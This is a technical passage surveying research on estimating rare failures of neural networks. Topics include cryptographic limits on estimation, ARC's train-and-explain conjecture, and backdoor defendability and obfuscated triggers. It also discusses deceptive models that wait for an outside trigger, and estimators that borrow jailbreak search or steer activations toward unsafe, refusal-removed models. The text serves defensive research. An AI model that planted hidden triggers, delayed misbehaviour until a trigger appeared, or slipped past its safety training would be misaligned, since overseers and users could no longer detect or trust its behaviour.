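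Suppose the builder picks a random seed s and sets y = G(s). Then s is a failing input, and almost certainly the only one, so p is 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. Suppose instead that the builder picks y at random from all 2^200 strings. G has at most 2^100 different outputs, so the chance that y is one of them is at most 2^-100. In this case p is almost certainly zero.

An estimate with bounded relative error is positive in the first case and zero in the second. If an efficient estimator achieved bounded relative error on even 60 percent of the networks of each kind, checking whether its answer is zero would distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. If the builder flips a coin to choose between the two methods, an efficient estimator can do no better than answer about 2^-101 every time, which is again the estimate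 1/(2N).

The SHA-256 example differs because it had more inputs than outputs. Nearly every target then has close to the average number of matching inputs, so where the target came from makes little difference. A generator has far more possible targets than inputs, so p depends entirely on whether some input produces the target.

Safety auditors could ignore a probability of 10^-30, but the same construction works with a 33-bit seed, for which p is about 10^-10. Trying every seed takes 8.6 billion runs, about as many as sampling would need. Designers of generators aim to ensure that no attack is faster than trying every seed. If they succeed, and each network uses a different variant of G so that nobody can tabulate the outputs in advance, no estimator can do much better than sampling on these networks. Such a claim about a fixed seed length can't be proved with complexity theory, but it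 is an ordinary assumption in practical cryptography.

### Average-case estimation and one-way functions

A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(r) for a random r, every efficient algorithm almost always fails to find an input that produces this output. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

A sampler is an efficient program S that turns random bits r into a string y. The probability that S produces a particular y is the tail probability of a network that outputs 1 when S(r) = y. Work by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby in 1989, and by Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin in 1990, led to a theorem that efficient algorithms can estimate these probabilities on average over strings y drawn from the sampler, for every sampler, if and only if one-way functions do not exist. The estimate must be within a constant factor of the true probability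 except on a small fraction of draws, which we can make smaller than any chosen power of 1/n for strings of length n. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) uses this notion of approximation.

One direction follows from the generator. Suppose the sampler flips a coin and outputs either G(s) for a random seed s or a random 200-bit string. The sampler then produces a given output of G with probability about 2^-101 and any other string with probability 2^-201. Even an estimate off by a factor of 2^49 would reveal whether y is an output of G.

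Conversely, suppose one-way functions do not exist. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* credits Impagliazzo and Luby with showing that an efficient algorithm can then, for most outputs y, draw a nearly uniform r with S(r) = y. Random parity constraints on r turn this into an estimate, as in Stockmeyer's method.

By the theorem, such estimators exist if and only if one-way functions do not. *Founding Quantum Cryptography on Quantum Advantage, or, Towards Cryptography from #P-Hardness* (2024) misstates this as an equivalence with the existence of one-way functions. Even if one-way functions do not exist, every candidate might still be hard to invert at some input lengths, so the theorem guarantees good estimates only at infinitely many lengths. A guarantee at every length requires the stronger assumption that no function is hard to invert even at infinitely many lengths. For quantum samplers,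 *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Quantum Cryptography* (2024) proves a similar result with one-way puzzles in place of one-way functions. A quantum computer can generate these puzzles together with their solutions, but cannot solve them given the puzzle alone.

A more important limit is that the theorem covers only networks that test for one of a sampler's own outputs. A program could instead generate networks that check random formulas, and those might be hard to estimate even if one-way functions did not exist. Accurate estimates are possible for most networks from every efficient program exactly when NP problems are easy on average. Such estimates would reveal whether p is zero, and so whether a randomly generated formula has a satisfying assignment. Conversely, Stockmeyer's method only requires checking whether a network has a failing input that meets some random constraints, and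 each check is itself a randomly generated NP problem. If NP problems were easy on average, one-way functions could not exist, but nobody has proved the converse. Most theorists expect that one-way functions exist, and if they do, both kinds of estimation are impossible.

*Hardness on Any Samplable Distribution Suffices* (Ilango, Ren and Santhanam, 2021) connects these probabilities to short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If y = G(s), a program can print y using the 100-bit seed and the code for G, whereas nearly every random y needs a program about as long as y. The paper proves that one-way functions exist exactly when Kolmogorov complexity is hard to approximate on the outputs of some sampler. This is because strings that a sampler produces frequently have short descriptions, since we can specify each by its position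 in a list of the likeliest strings, while most strings that it produces rarely do not.

The Alignment Research Center has considered using a compression of the network as the explanation. The compression would be a much shorter program that quickly rebuilds the network, and an estimator could analyze this program instead of the original. For the generator network, the useful compression is the seed. If G is secure, no efficient algorithm can find the seed from y, or even tell whether there is one.

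### Following the training process

The builder who computed y = G(s) had the seed s, and anyone watching could have recorded it. An estimator given s could run G once, confirm that the output is y, and conclude that p is at least 2^-100. The Alignment Research Center makes the same point about training, calling it an "existence proof" that an efficient process can have this kind of information.

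The Center turns this idea into a conjecture, the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. Under the conjecture, every network architecture has an estimator that works with any training algorithm T. T turns random bits r, which determine the initial weights and the choice of training data, into parameters θ. Each T must also have an explaining algorithm E, which turns the same bits into an explanation π in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. Given π, the estimator has to meet the three conditions of the basic principle, except that the averages in the error bound are now over r as well as random contexts.

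The basic principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited time, so T can choose the worst parameters and E can choose the most helpful explanation. Limiting both times makes the conjecture useful. If E takes exactly as long as T, explaining a network doubles the total computing time, which the Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. But the principle would also allow E to take 50 times as long as T, and few developers could afford that for their largest models.

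Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that finding an explanation could plausibly take about as much computation as training the network. If training is a random search over networks, and an explanation needs no more bits than the network, then a random search over explanations takes no longer than training. If training instead makes small random changes and keeps those that help, the same argument applies to each step, provided that the explanation changes by no more bits than the network does. The Center expects gradient descent, the method that trains real networks, to be similar, although it is harder to analyze.

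An explanation can be longer than what it explains. In the simulation called the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, yet a regularity in the grid may be due to a particular pattern of 250 cells. The Center answers that gliders, a well-known pattern that travels across the grid, can cause a strong regularity only if they often form from random cells, so a search that simulates as many random cells as the model does will find them too. This answer is much weaker for rare failures. A pattern that forms in one run out of a trillion can cause a failure with probability 10^-12, and finding the pattern by simulation would take about a trillion runs, as many as sampling would. The Center said it had no strong argument that explanations can always be found with this little computation, and no compelling counterexample.

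David Matolcsi raises a different worry about computation in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects these facts. A search that rewards deeper explanations might continue toward a theory of gravity, which could take arbitrarily more computation than training. The researcher who replied in 2026 no longer sees a need to decide which facts should be explained. In the newer plan, the explanation describes only the structure that training put into the network, and the estimator handles unstructured details by using more computation when more is available.

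The Center has tried this approach on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which gradient descent trains only the output weights. The explanation is a set of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial, and the Center believes E can learn them during training. In 2025 the Center was still looking for an efficient way to sum the series that turns these coefficients into an estimate.

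The conjecture, like the basic principle, sets only a weak requirement on estimates for very rare failures. For the generator network, an estimator that always answers zero meets the error bound until the budget reaches about 2^100 runs. E could easily record the seed, but the principle doesn't require it to.

### Explanations that nobody can check

The explanation π may contain claims that the estimator cannot verify. Suppose each candidate network behaves like a random function that outputs 0 or 1 on each of 250,000 inputs. The average output of a typical candidate is within about 0.001 of 0.5. If T measures a million candidates and keeps the one with the highest average, that average will be about 0.505. Nothing in the chosen network's structure explains the excess. E can only state in π that T kept the highest of a million, and the estimator has to accept this claim without checking it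 and raise its estimate from 0.5 to 0.505. Checking the claim would take tens of thousands of runs.

The Alignment Research Center accepts this for two reasons. First, the principle already guarantees accuracy on average over the randomness of training. Second, in cases like the one just described, E can detect that T picked an unusual network but has no short proof of it. Requiring proof would also make the estimator much slower. Parameters that take up |θ| bits have 2^|θ| possible values, and the most extreme of that many random candidates is about 1.2√|θ| standard deviations from the average. To allow for such strong selection without trusting π, the estimator would need about |θ| times as much computation, or about a billion times as much for a network with a billion bits of parameters.

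In the generator example, a warning about the network is easy to verify because the explanation can include the seed that produced y, and one run of G confirms it. A reassurance is harder to verify because it depends on y being random, and an explanation cannot include comparable evidence for that.

### Networks without a training record

Open-weight models are usually released without the random bits, data and intermediate steps of training, which an auditor needs to run E. If the developer supplies a finished explanation instead, the auditor has to trust it, and a dishonest developer could choose y = G(s) and claim that y is random.

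Wu thinks it unlikely that an efficient method could find explanations from the finished network alone, even for networks that an efficient process can produce. One reason is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally long programs with identical behavior it came from. Suppose someone gives a circuit a surprising property by adding a special rule for certain inputs. The rule might be easy to spot in the original circuit, but after obfuscation it can be detected only through its effect on the circuit's behavior. If that effect is rare enough, sampling will not reveal it.

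Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study what a defender can achieve without knowing how a function was built. In their game, an attacker first chooses an input distribution D and a function f from some class, such as all circuits of a certain size. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from D. The attacker responds with a second function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on x* and may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must tell which. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

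The trigger x* must be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function f that treats x* as a special case and produce f* by moving the special case elsewhere. The defender could then only guess whether a function was backdoored, because f would look exactly like a backdoored function.

A defender with unlimited computation does well if the trigger is rare enough. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

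max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every combination of outputs. For a dimension of 1,000 and ε = 10^-9, the defender loses about one game in a million, up to that constant. The winning strategy draws random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and learns a new function from these examples. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the new function tends to agree with f. The defender repeats this several times and raises an alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the received function on the given input.

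This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy succeeds whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial. They show that every class an algorithm can efficiently learn from random examples is efficiently defendable. They also show that if programs have access to a shared random function, some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

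The paper proves that efficient defense is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. No polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if f* differs from f on only one of the 2^n inputs. The obstacle is purely computational, since a defender with unlimited computation would almost always win because these circuits have polynomial VC dimension. In one respect, this result is stronger than the generator example, because the defender has the suspicious input and still can't recognize it.

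Decision trees show how structure can help. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose f and f* have at most 1,000 leaves each, D is uniform, and ε is 10^-12. If x* reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*, the two trees check at most a + b of its bits. They give different outputs on every input that shares those bits with x*. Such inputs make up at least 2^-(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. But a random input reaches depth 20 or more in f less than 0.1 percent of the time, because at most 1,000 leaves are that deep and each receives at most one input in 2^20. So x* almost always reaches depth 21 or more in f*. The defender can run the tree once, without sampling, and raise an alarm if the given input reaches depth 20.

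The structure of other functions can be harder to read. Thomas Read found a formula that outputs 1 on the single trigger (1, 1, ..., 1, 0), where the original formula outputs 0. On random inputs, each gate receives each combination of inputs at least one eighth of the time, so a defender who looks for unusual activity at individual gates finds nothing. If the defender first rewrites the formula in an equivalent form, one part of it is active on the trigger and almost never on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defense exists for all polynomial-size formulas.

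Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir also show that an attacker can plant triggers in some models so that no efficient inspection of the finished model detects them. These results explain why the reply depends so heavily on the training record. In the obfuscated-circuit example, Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the secret key used to build f* could easily recognize the trigger. They doubt that ordinary training would produce that construction, but find it much more plausible that training obfuscates a network in a looser sense.

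### Structure that training finds by luck or brute force

With a complete record, E can follow a brute-force search with a reasonable amount of computation. The time limit even allows E to repeat all of training. If T tried a trillion seeds until one produced y, E can report the successful seed without repeating the search.

The principle tolerates luck that training does not detect, because it averages the error over all the random choices that training might make. For example, a random y has at most a 2^-100 chance of being an output of G. If it is one, nothing available to T or E indicates this, but the case is far too unlikely to matter. Such cases would matter if training made them common, but training can select directly only for effects that appear in its own runs. If training runs a network 10^13 times, a failure with probability 10^-16 has only about a 0.1 percent chance of occurring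 even once. Failures that rare must be accidents or side effects of structure that training selected for another reason.

Wu would allow an estimator to miss behaviors that arise by accident. For example, part of a network might output 1 on a tiny fraction of inputs, for reasons too complicated to analyze. If training never adjusted that part for its effect, the model probably can't base a plan on exactly when it outputs 1, so a rough guess based on random networks may be enough. An explanation only has to cover the structure that the model relies on to achieve its goals. Wu acknowledges that models can also do serious harm by accident, such as by recommending a chemical they haven't learned is toxic, but expects such harm to be more limited than deliberate harm. This judgment about which failures matter most does not make the estimate of p any more accurate, and an auditor whose detector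 C flags toxic recommendations would still need to count the accidental ones.

The record should be most useful for side effects. Wu suggests starting with an empty explanation and updating it at every step of training, in the hope that a single step of gradient descent is too small to plant a complete backdoor. An explanation built this way would include the mechanism that causes a rare failure. But the estimator would still have to determine how often that mechanism produces the failure. If that frequency depends on a function like G, following every step of training may not help.

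### Triggers that depend on outside information

Suppose an attacker computes y = G(s) on a private computer and slips y into the training data, and the network learns to misbehave when its input x satisfies G(x) = y. The developer's complete record of training shows when y arrived, but it does not contain s. The attacker knows s, which triggers the misbehavior, but was not part of the training process.

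This example doesn't formally contradict the train-and-explain principle. The principle requires only that a suitable E exist for every T, and when y is a fixed part of T, an algorithm with s written into its code is a suitable E. But the developer doesn't know s and has no efficient way to write that algorithm. E is therefore useful only if someone can construct it from information the developer has.

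The Alignment Research Center also considers a deceptive system that chooses the trigger itself. It might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve after its release, or for events that it predicts from obscure sociological principles. The Center aims to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does, so that the estimate includes anything the system knows about its future inputs. The estimator doesn't need to solve the puzzle, since the system can't solve it either. But it does need to recognize from the network that a correct solution would trigger the behavior, and D must give non-negligible probability to prompts that contain one, as in the RSA-2048 example.

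Ordinary tools raise a similar problem. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a model may succeed at a task because it runs code in a Python interpreter, searches the internet or asks people for help. Its weights don't fully describe any of these, so an explanation of the weights alone can't account for the model's success. Matolcsi says the Center answered that the explanation should contain as much information about the outside world as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with explaining what the model does rather than what it believes.

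The 2026 reply proposes learning the necessary facts about the environment during training, much as the model learns them. These might include the fact that a calculator returns correct answers. The explanation would assume these facts and derive the model's behavior from them. Because gradient descent changes the model only through its training loss, the researcher expects that facts sufficient to predict the loss would include everything the model could have learned about its environment. The Center has spent less time on this part of the plan and wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first.

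## How estimators that do not search have performed

On small trained language models, methods that searched for failing inputs gave better estimates than methods that did not, at least as Wu and Hilton scored them. Their tests used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. Inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions, with each token sampled independently. One distribution produced hexadecimal characters, for example, and others produced Spanish text or Python code that ended with a colon.

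For nearly every combination of model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5 of being the model's top choice. Measuring these probabilities had taken four billion runs, and each method had about 65,536 runs to estimate them.

### Two methods that need failing inputs

Importance sampling replaces D with another distribution, Q, that favors failing inputs. It weights each failing input x by D(x)/Q(x), the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, and averages over all draws from Q. Suppose a model shows the target behavior only if three positions contain particular tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the true probability is 10^-9. If Q raises each token's probability to one half, an eighth of the draws fail, and each failure has weight (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10^-9. The expected average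 is 10^-9, the true probability, and 65,536 draws typically estimate it to within about 1 percent.

The hard part is finding a good Q. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to approximate how much each token would raise the target token's logit, the score the model gives it. It makes the helpful tokens more likely, draws 256 inputs from the new distribution, and recalculates the gradients. It repeats this 256 times. Because ITGIS chooses the token at each position independently, it can't favor a combination such as "the last two tokens are the same" without favoring particular tokens.

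Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can favor such combinations. It takes a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and using gradients to propose promising replacements. A rule for accepting or rejecting each change makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to

D(x) × exp(target logit / T),

where a lower temperature T makes the walk favor high logits more strongly. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm that finds jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training.

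Both methods return zero unless they find a failing input. Conversely, any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if someone can calculate the weights.

### Two methods that extrapolate

Wu and Hilton's other two methods run the model only on ordinary inputs from D and extrapolate from its activations or logits. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, records how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit. It fits a Gaussian to these differences and calculates the probability of reaching zero. If the difference averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2, reaching zero takes six standard deviations, and the estimate is about 10^-9. (The version they tested uses a similar formula with adjustable parameters.)

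Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the vector of 512 numbers that each of these models computes just before choosing a token. It collects 65,536 such vectors and transforms them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then splits each vector into a component *a* along one chosen direction and a remainder *b*. QLD presumes that *a* and *b* are independent, so it can pair the *a* from one input with the *b* from any input, which gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The estimate is the fraction of combinations that would lead the model to choose the target token.

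QLD doesn't have to try all of these combinations, because for any given b, the values of a that make the model output the target token form a single interval. It sorts the values of a once and then looks up how many lie in each interval.

Recombining the two parts helps most when they contribute equally to the behavior. Suppose a and b are independent standard normal variables and the behavior has probability 10^-9. QLD needs about 32,000 inputs to give a positive estimate consistently if the behavior occurs when a + b is large, and about 100,000 if it occurs when a + 2b is large. If the behavior depends on a alone, recombining the parts doesn't help, and QLD needs about a billion inputs, as plain sampling does. Wu and Hilton try to balance the two parts by using the direction of the shortest transformed vector that gives the target token the highest logit.

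QLD's combinations need not come from real inputs, so it can give a positive estimate without a failing input, but it may also count combinations that the model never produces.

### Search won on small transformers

The table gives Wu and Hilton's loss for each method, averaged over the eight distributions, where lower is better. A method that always underestimated by a factor of 4, or always overestimated by a factor of 11, would have a loss of about 1.5. The method in the first row gives the same estimate for every token, chosen to minimize the loss. It stands in for plain sampling, which almost always returns zero at these probabilities.

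| Method | Needs failing inputs? | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | No | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | No | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | No | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | Yes | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | Yes | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish text on the one-layer model. It trailed the best method by the most on the four-layer model, with prompts that pair letters with words, as in "A for American". QLD's loss there was 2.39, barely better than a constant's 2.50, while MHIS's was 0.55. QLD's advantage over the constant also shrank as the models grew, from a 32 percent lower loss with one layer to 18 percent with four. ITGIS also did worse on larger models, which Wu and Hilton attribute to those models being harder to approximate as linear functions.

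When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more than 65,536 inputs, its performance improved but leveled off below that of the search methods. The error caused by unequal contributions from a and b shrinks as the number of samples grows, so the remaining error must come from treating a and b as independent when they are not.

The test favored search in some ways. ITGIS requires inputs with independent tokens, and both search methods require the exact probability of each input under D. They also need gradients and a fresh set of runs for every target token. MHIS used about 98,000 runs per target token, including a warm-up period, or about 25 million for 256 tokens. QLD reused the same 65,536 runs for all 256.

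Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it could offer a new way to make models safer. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the model is trained on the failing inputs that the search found. Training it to lower an estimate like QLD's could, in principle, reduce a behavior that nobody has managed to trigger.

### When search finds nothing

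Wu and Hilton's scores depend on a correction that an auditor couldn't make, because fitting it requires knowing the true probabilities of other target tokens. Their loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they replaced each raw estimate x with ax^c + b and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss. The constant b turns every zero into a reasonable positive guess, which helps methods that often return zero.

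Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without this correction, using their score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. ITGIS and MHIS often found no failing inputs for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD gave positive estimates, but these were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced GA-AMLS, a method that searches among activation vectors instead of inputs. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs. Starting with 2,000 vectors, it keeps the 40 percent that come closest to making the target token the model's top prediction and copies them until there are 2,000 again. It then moves the copies at random, guided by the fitted distribution, and rejects any move that would take a vector below that round's cutoff. It repeats this until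 the target token is the top prediction, then multiplies the fractions kept in each round to estimate the probability. Since 0.4^23 is about 7 × 10^-10, 23 rounds are enough to reach probabilities below one in a billion.

The methods that work with activations performed best on a score that penalizes underestimates and overestimates about equally. For Python inputs ending with a colon on the four-layer model, GA-AMLS scored 11 and QLD 34, compared with 152 for MHIS and 768 for ITGIS (lower is better). GA-AMLS was the best method overall on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates.

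The difference in scoring also explains much of this reversal. With the settings behind those numbers, Parulekar and Liu's score penalizes an estimate of zero for a behavior with probability 10^-5 by about 3,400 points, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction by about 3. A few zeros can therefore dominate an average, whereas Wu and Hilton's correction makes zeros nearly harmless. Parulekar and Liu's score is closer to the situation of an auditor who has no true probabilities to calibrate with.

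On hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model, GA-AMLS scored 273, worse than QLD (66) and MHIS (137). Parulekar and Liu attribute its severe underestimates there to a mismatch between the tails of the fitted distribution and those of the real activations. Like QLD, GA-AMLS may also count activation vectors that no sequence of tokens can produce.

These results are the most direct evidence that an estimator can give useful answers about a trained language model when search fails. But the search failed only because its budget was limited. Wu and Hilton's four billion random inputs included some that produced each target token, since that is how they measured the true probabilities. For a behavior of probability 10^-9, only about four inputs produced it, so the measured probability has a standard error of about 48 percent. A test that measures the true probabilities by sampling cannot include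 a behavior that is infeasible to trigger. Testing an estimator on such a behavior would require a network whose failure probability is known from its construction, such as one that checks a cryptographic hash.

### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues found much larger gains on networks with random weights. They used cumulant propagation, which runs no inputs through the network. Each network has n units per layer and takes n independent standard normal inputs.

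Each sampled run takes about n² operations, so sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε². Cumulant propagation up to order K has a mean squared error of about 1/n^K. Sampling would need about n^K runs, or n^(K+2) operations, to match that. The basic version of cumulant propagation takes about n^(K+1) operations, and for K of 3 or more, a version that stores the cumulants in compressed form takes about n^K.

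Because K must be a whole number, the algorithm sometimes has to be more accurate than requested, which reduces the gain it can guarantee. Wu and colleagues prove that the compressed version reaches the requested error in time O(n/ε²), which is n times faster than sampling. The theorem assumes fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, as their error bound does. It also requires that ε be at most about 1/n and shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

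The NP-hardness results don't apply to this theorem because they are about worst-case networks, and about either relative error or exponentially small additive error. The theorem covers the average error over random weights, and sampling can already reach the same accuracy in polynomial time. The theorem therefore gives a faster way to do a calculation that was already feasible, but it does not bound the relative error of a tiny probability.

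In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers of width n, where K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. By that formula, going from two layers to eight multiplies the fourth-order error by 4^4 = 256, whereas sampling's error doesn't depend on depth. The formula also implies that, at any fixed depth, the algorithm would regain its advantage in a wide enough network.

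These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Measured by running time on a GPU, the algorithm still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but it generally did worse relative to sampling than it did by operation count. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to their unoptimized code.

In a test of tail probabilities, the last ReLUs in the four-layer networks were replaced with units that output 1 if their total input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Third-order cumulant propagation was compared with sampling that used about the same compute, enough for 5,695 runs. Sampling becomes worse than always answering zero for probabilities below about 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10^-4. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10^-6. Sampling would need more than six million runs to do as well. Cumulant propagation remained better than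 every other method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1.8 × 10^-4. Below that, no method did much better than answering zero.

Most of the gain came from the third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian to each total. The Gaussian did about equally well whether its mean and variance came from samples or from cumulant propagation, and in both cases most of the error came from ignoring higher-order cumulants. Adding a third cumulant measured from samples helped, but calculating it from the weights worked better.

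This experiment shows that an estimator can measure rare behavior without seeing a single failure. It doesn't show that the estimator works where search is hard, because failing inputs are trivial to find in these networks. The networks have no added constants, so multiplying an input by 7 multiplies every unit's total by 7. If an ordinary input gives a total of 0.5, seven times that input gives 3.5 and is a failing input. Such an input may be extremely unlikely under D, so finding it reveals little about p. But because it is so easy to find, the test can't separate the difficulty of estimation from that of search.

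In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported similar progress on other random problems. These included estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula and the probability that a random vector lies on the correct side of many random planes at once. For the second problem, the algorithm adds one plane at a time and approximates the result after each step with a simple polynomial, whose average it can calculate exactly.

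### After training changes the weights

Training can create the relationships that cumulant propagation ignores. The Alignment Research Center does not expect the method to work even on a network with one hidden layer and trained output weights, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones. Leaving out the high-order cumulants can then discard most of the answer.

As of 2025, the Center's alternative, which describes such a network as a polynomial, still lacked an efficient way to sum the resulting series. Summing it by brute force is fast enough only if the hidden layer is enormous, not just large, compared with the input. The Center had not yet tested the approach in practice.

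Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation to train a network. They took a random network 16 units wide and trained one 8 units wide to imitate it, using gradient descent on the estimated error instead of sampled errors. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns, so the guarantee on the estimates no longer holds. Another is that the estimates have a consistent bias, whereas random sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps. The experiment measured average error on tiny networks and did not involve rare failures.

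Results on trained transformers come from methods such as QLD and GA-AMLS, which are only partly mechanistic. They compute the last step from the model's weights but estimate the distribution of activations from samples. If a deceptive model's dangerous activations never appear in the samples and can't be inferred from the ordinary ones, these methods can't account for them.

### Rare replies from full language models

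Several 2026 studies estimate rare failures in language models with billions of weights. Most of them measure a different probability, namely how often a model's randomly sampled replies to one fixed prompt are harmful. Here a failing input is a series of random choices that produces a harmful reply. An estimate for one prompt does not cover the risk that some other, rare prompt triggers bad behavior.

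Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling by making an unsafe version of the model. They calculate the average difference between the original model's activations on unsafe and safe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to the activations as the model generates a reply. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can blend the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the original model partway through a reply.

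The method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10^-4. The comparison can't confirm much smaller estimates, because a harmful reply with probability 10^-6 would appear in only about 1 in 100 sets of 10,000 replies. Angell and colleagues left out prompts for which none of the 10,000 replies were harmful.

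Estimates for the model Phi-4 suggest that its probability of complying with a request depends heavily on the wording. For one request, the estimated probability was 5 × 10^-12. After an innocent-looking rewording, it was 1.5 × 10^-3, or 300 million times higher. Even a perfect estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues address this by estimating the risk for a sample of prompts and using those estimates to predict the worst case among new ones. Their predictions were reliable on held-out rewordings of the same requests.

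Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), extrapolate instead of reweighting. They mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and vary the proportions. Once the mixture's compliance rate is below about 50 percent, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share increases. For example, if the mixture complies 10 percent of the time when the original's share is 0.6 and 1 percent when it is 0.7, extending the line to a share of 1 gives an estimated rate of 10^-5 for the original model.

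They tested this on prompts that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which would get at least one harmful reply in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and it beat importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling drew replies directly from the unsafe model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues used. The test also measured how well each method ranked the prompts, not how accurate its estimates were, so overestimating every probability by a factor of 100 would not have lowered a method's score.

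Extrapolation can give a positive estimate even if the original model never produces a harmful reply during testing. But it assumes that the same tendency causes harmful replies in the mixtures and in the original model. If the original model also had a separate mechanism that made one reply in 10,000 harmful, and mixing suppressed or hid it, the line could still predict one in a billion. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that they only observed the straight-line pattern and that it may not hold elsewhere.

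*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) directs the search while the model is writing, using only the original model. It periodically allocates more samples to partial replies that seem, from the model's internal activations, to be heading toward a failure. If one partial reply is split into ten copies, each copy carries a tenth of its weight, so the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk through complete replies, and its experiments mainly concern the readability of a small model's stories.

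Ideally, the probability that a given partial reply ends in failure would guide such a search. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the model has written anything, this is the very probability that the researchers want to estimate. Practical methods must use a rougher signal. If nothing in a partial reply or the model's activations predicts a failure, reallocating the budget gives no advantage over plain sampling.
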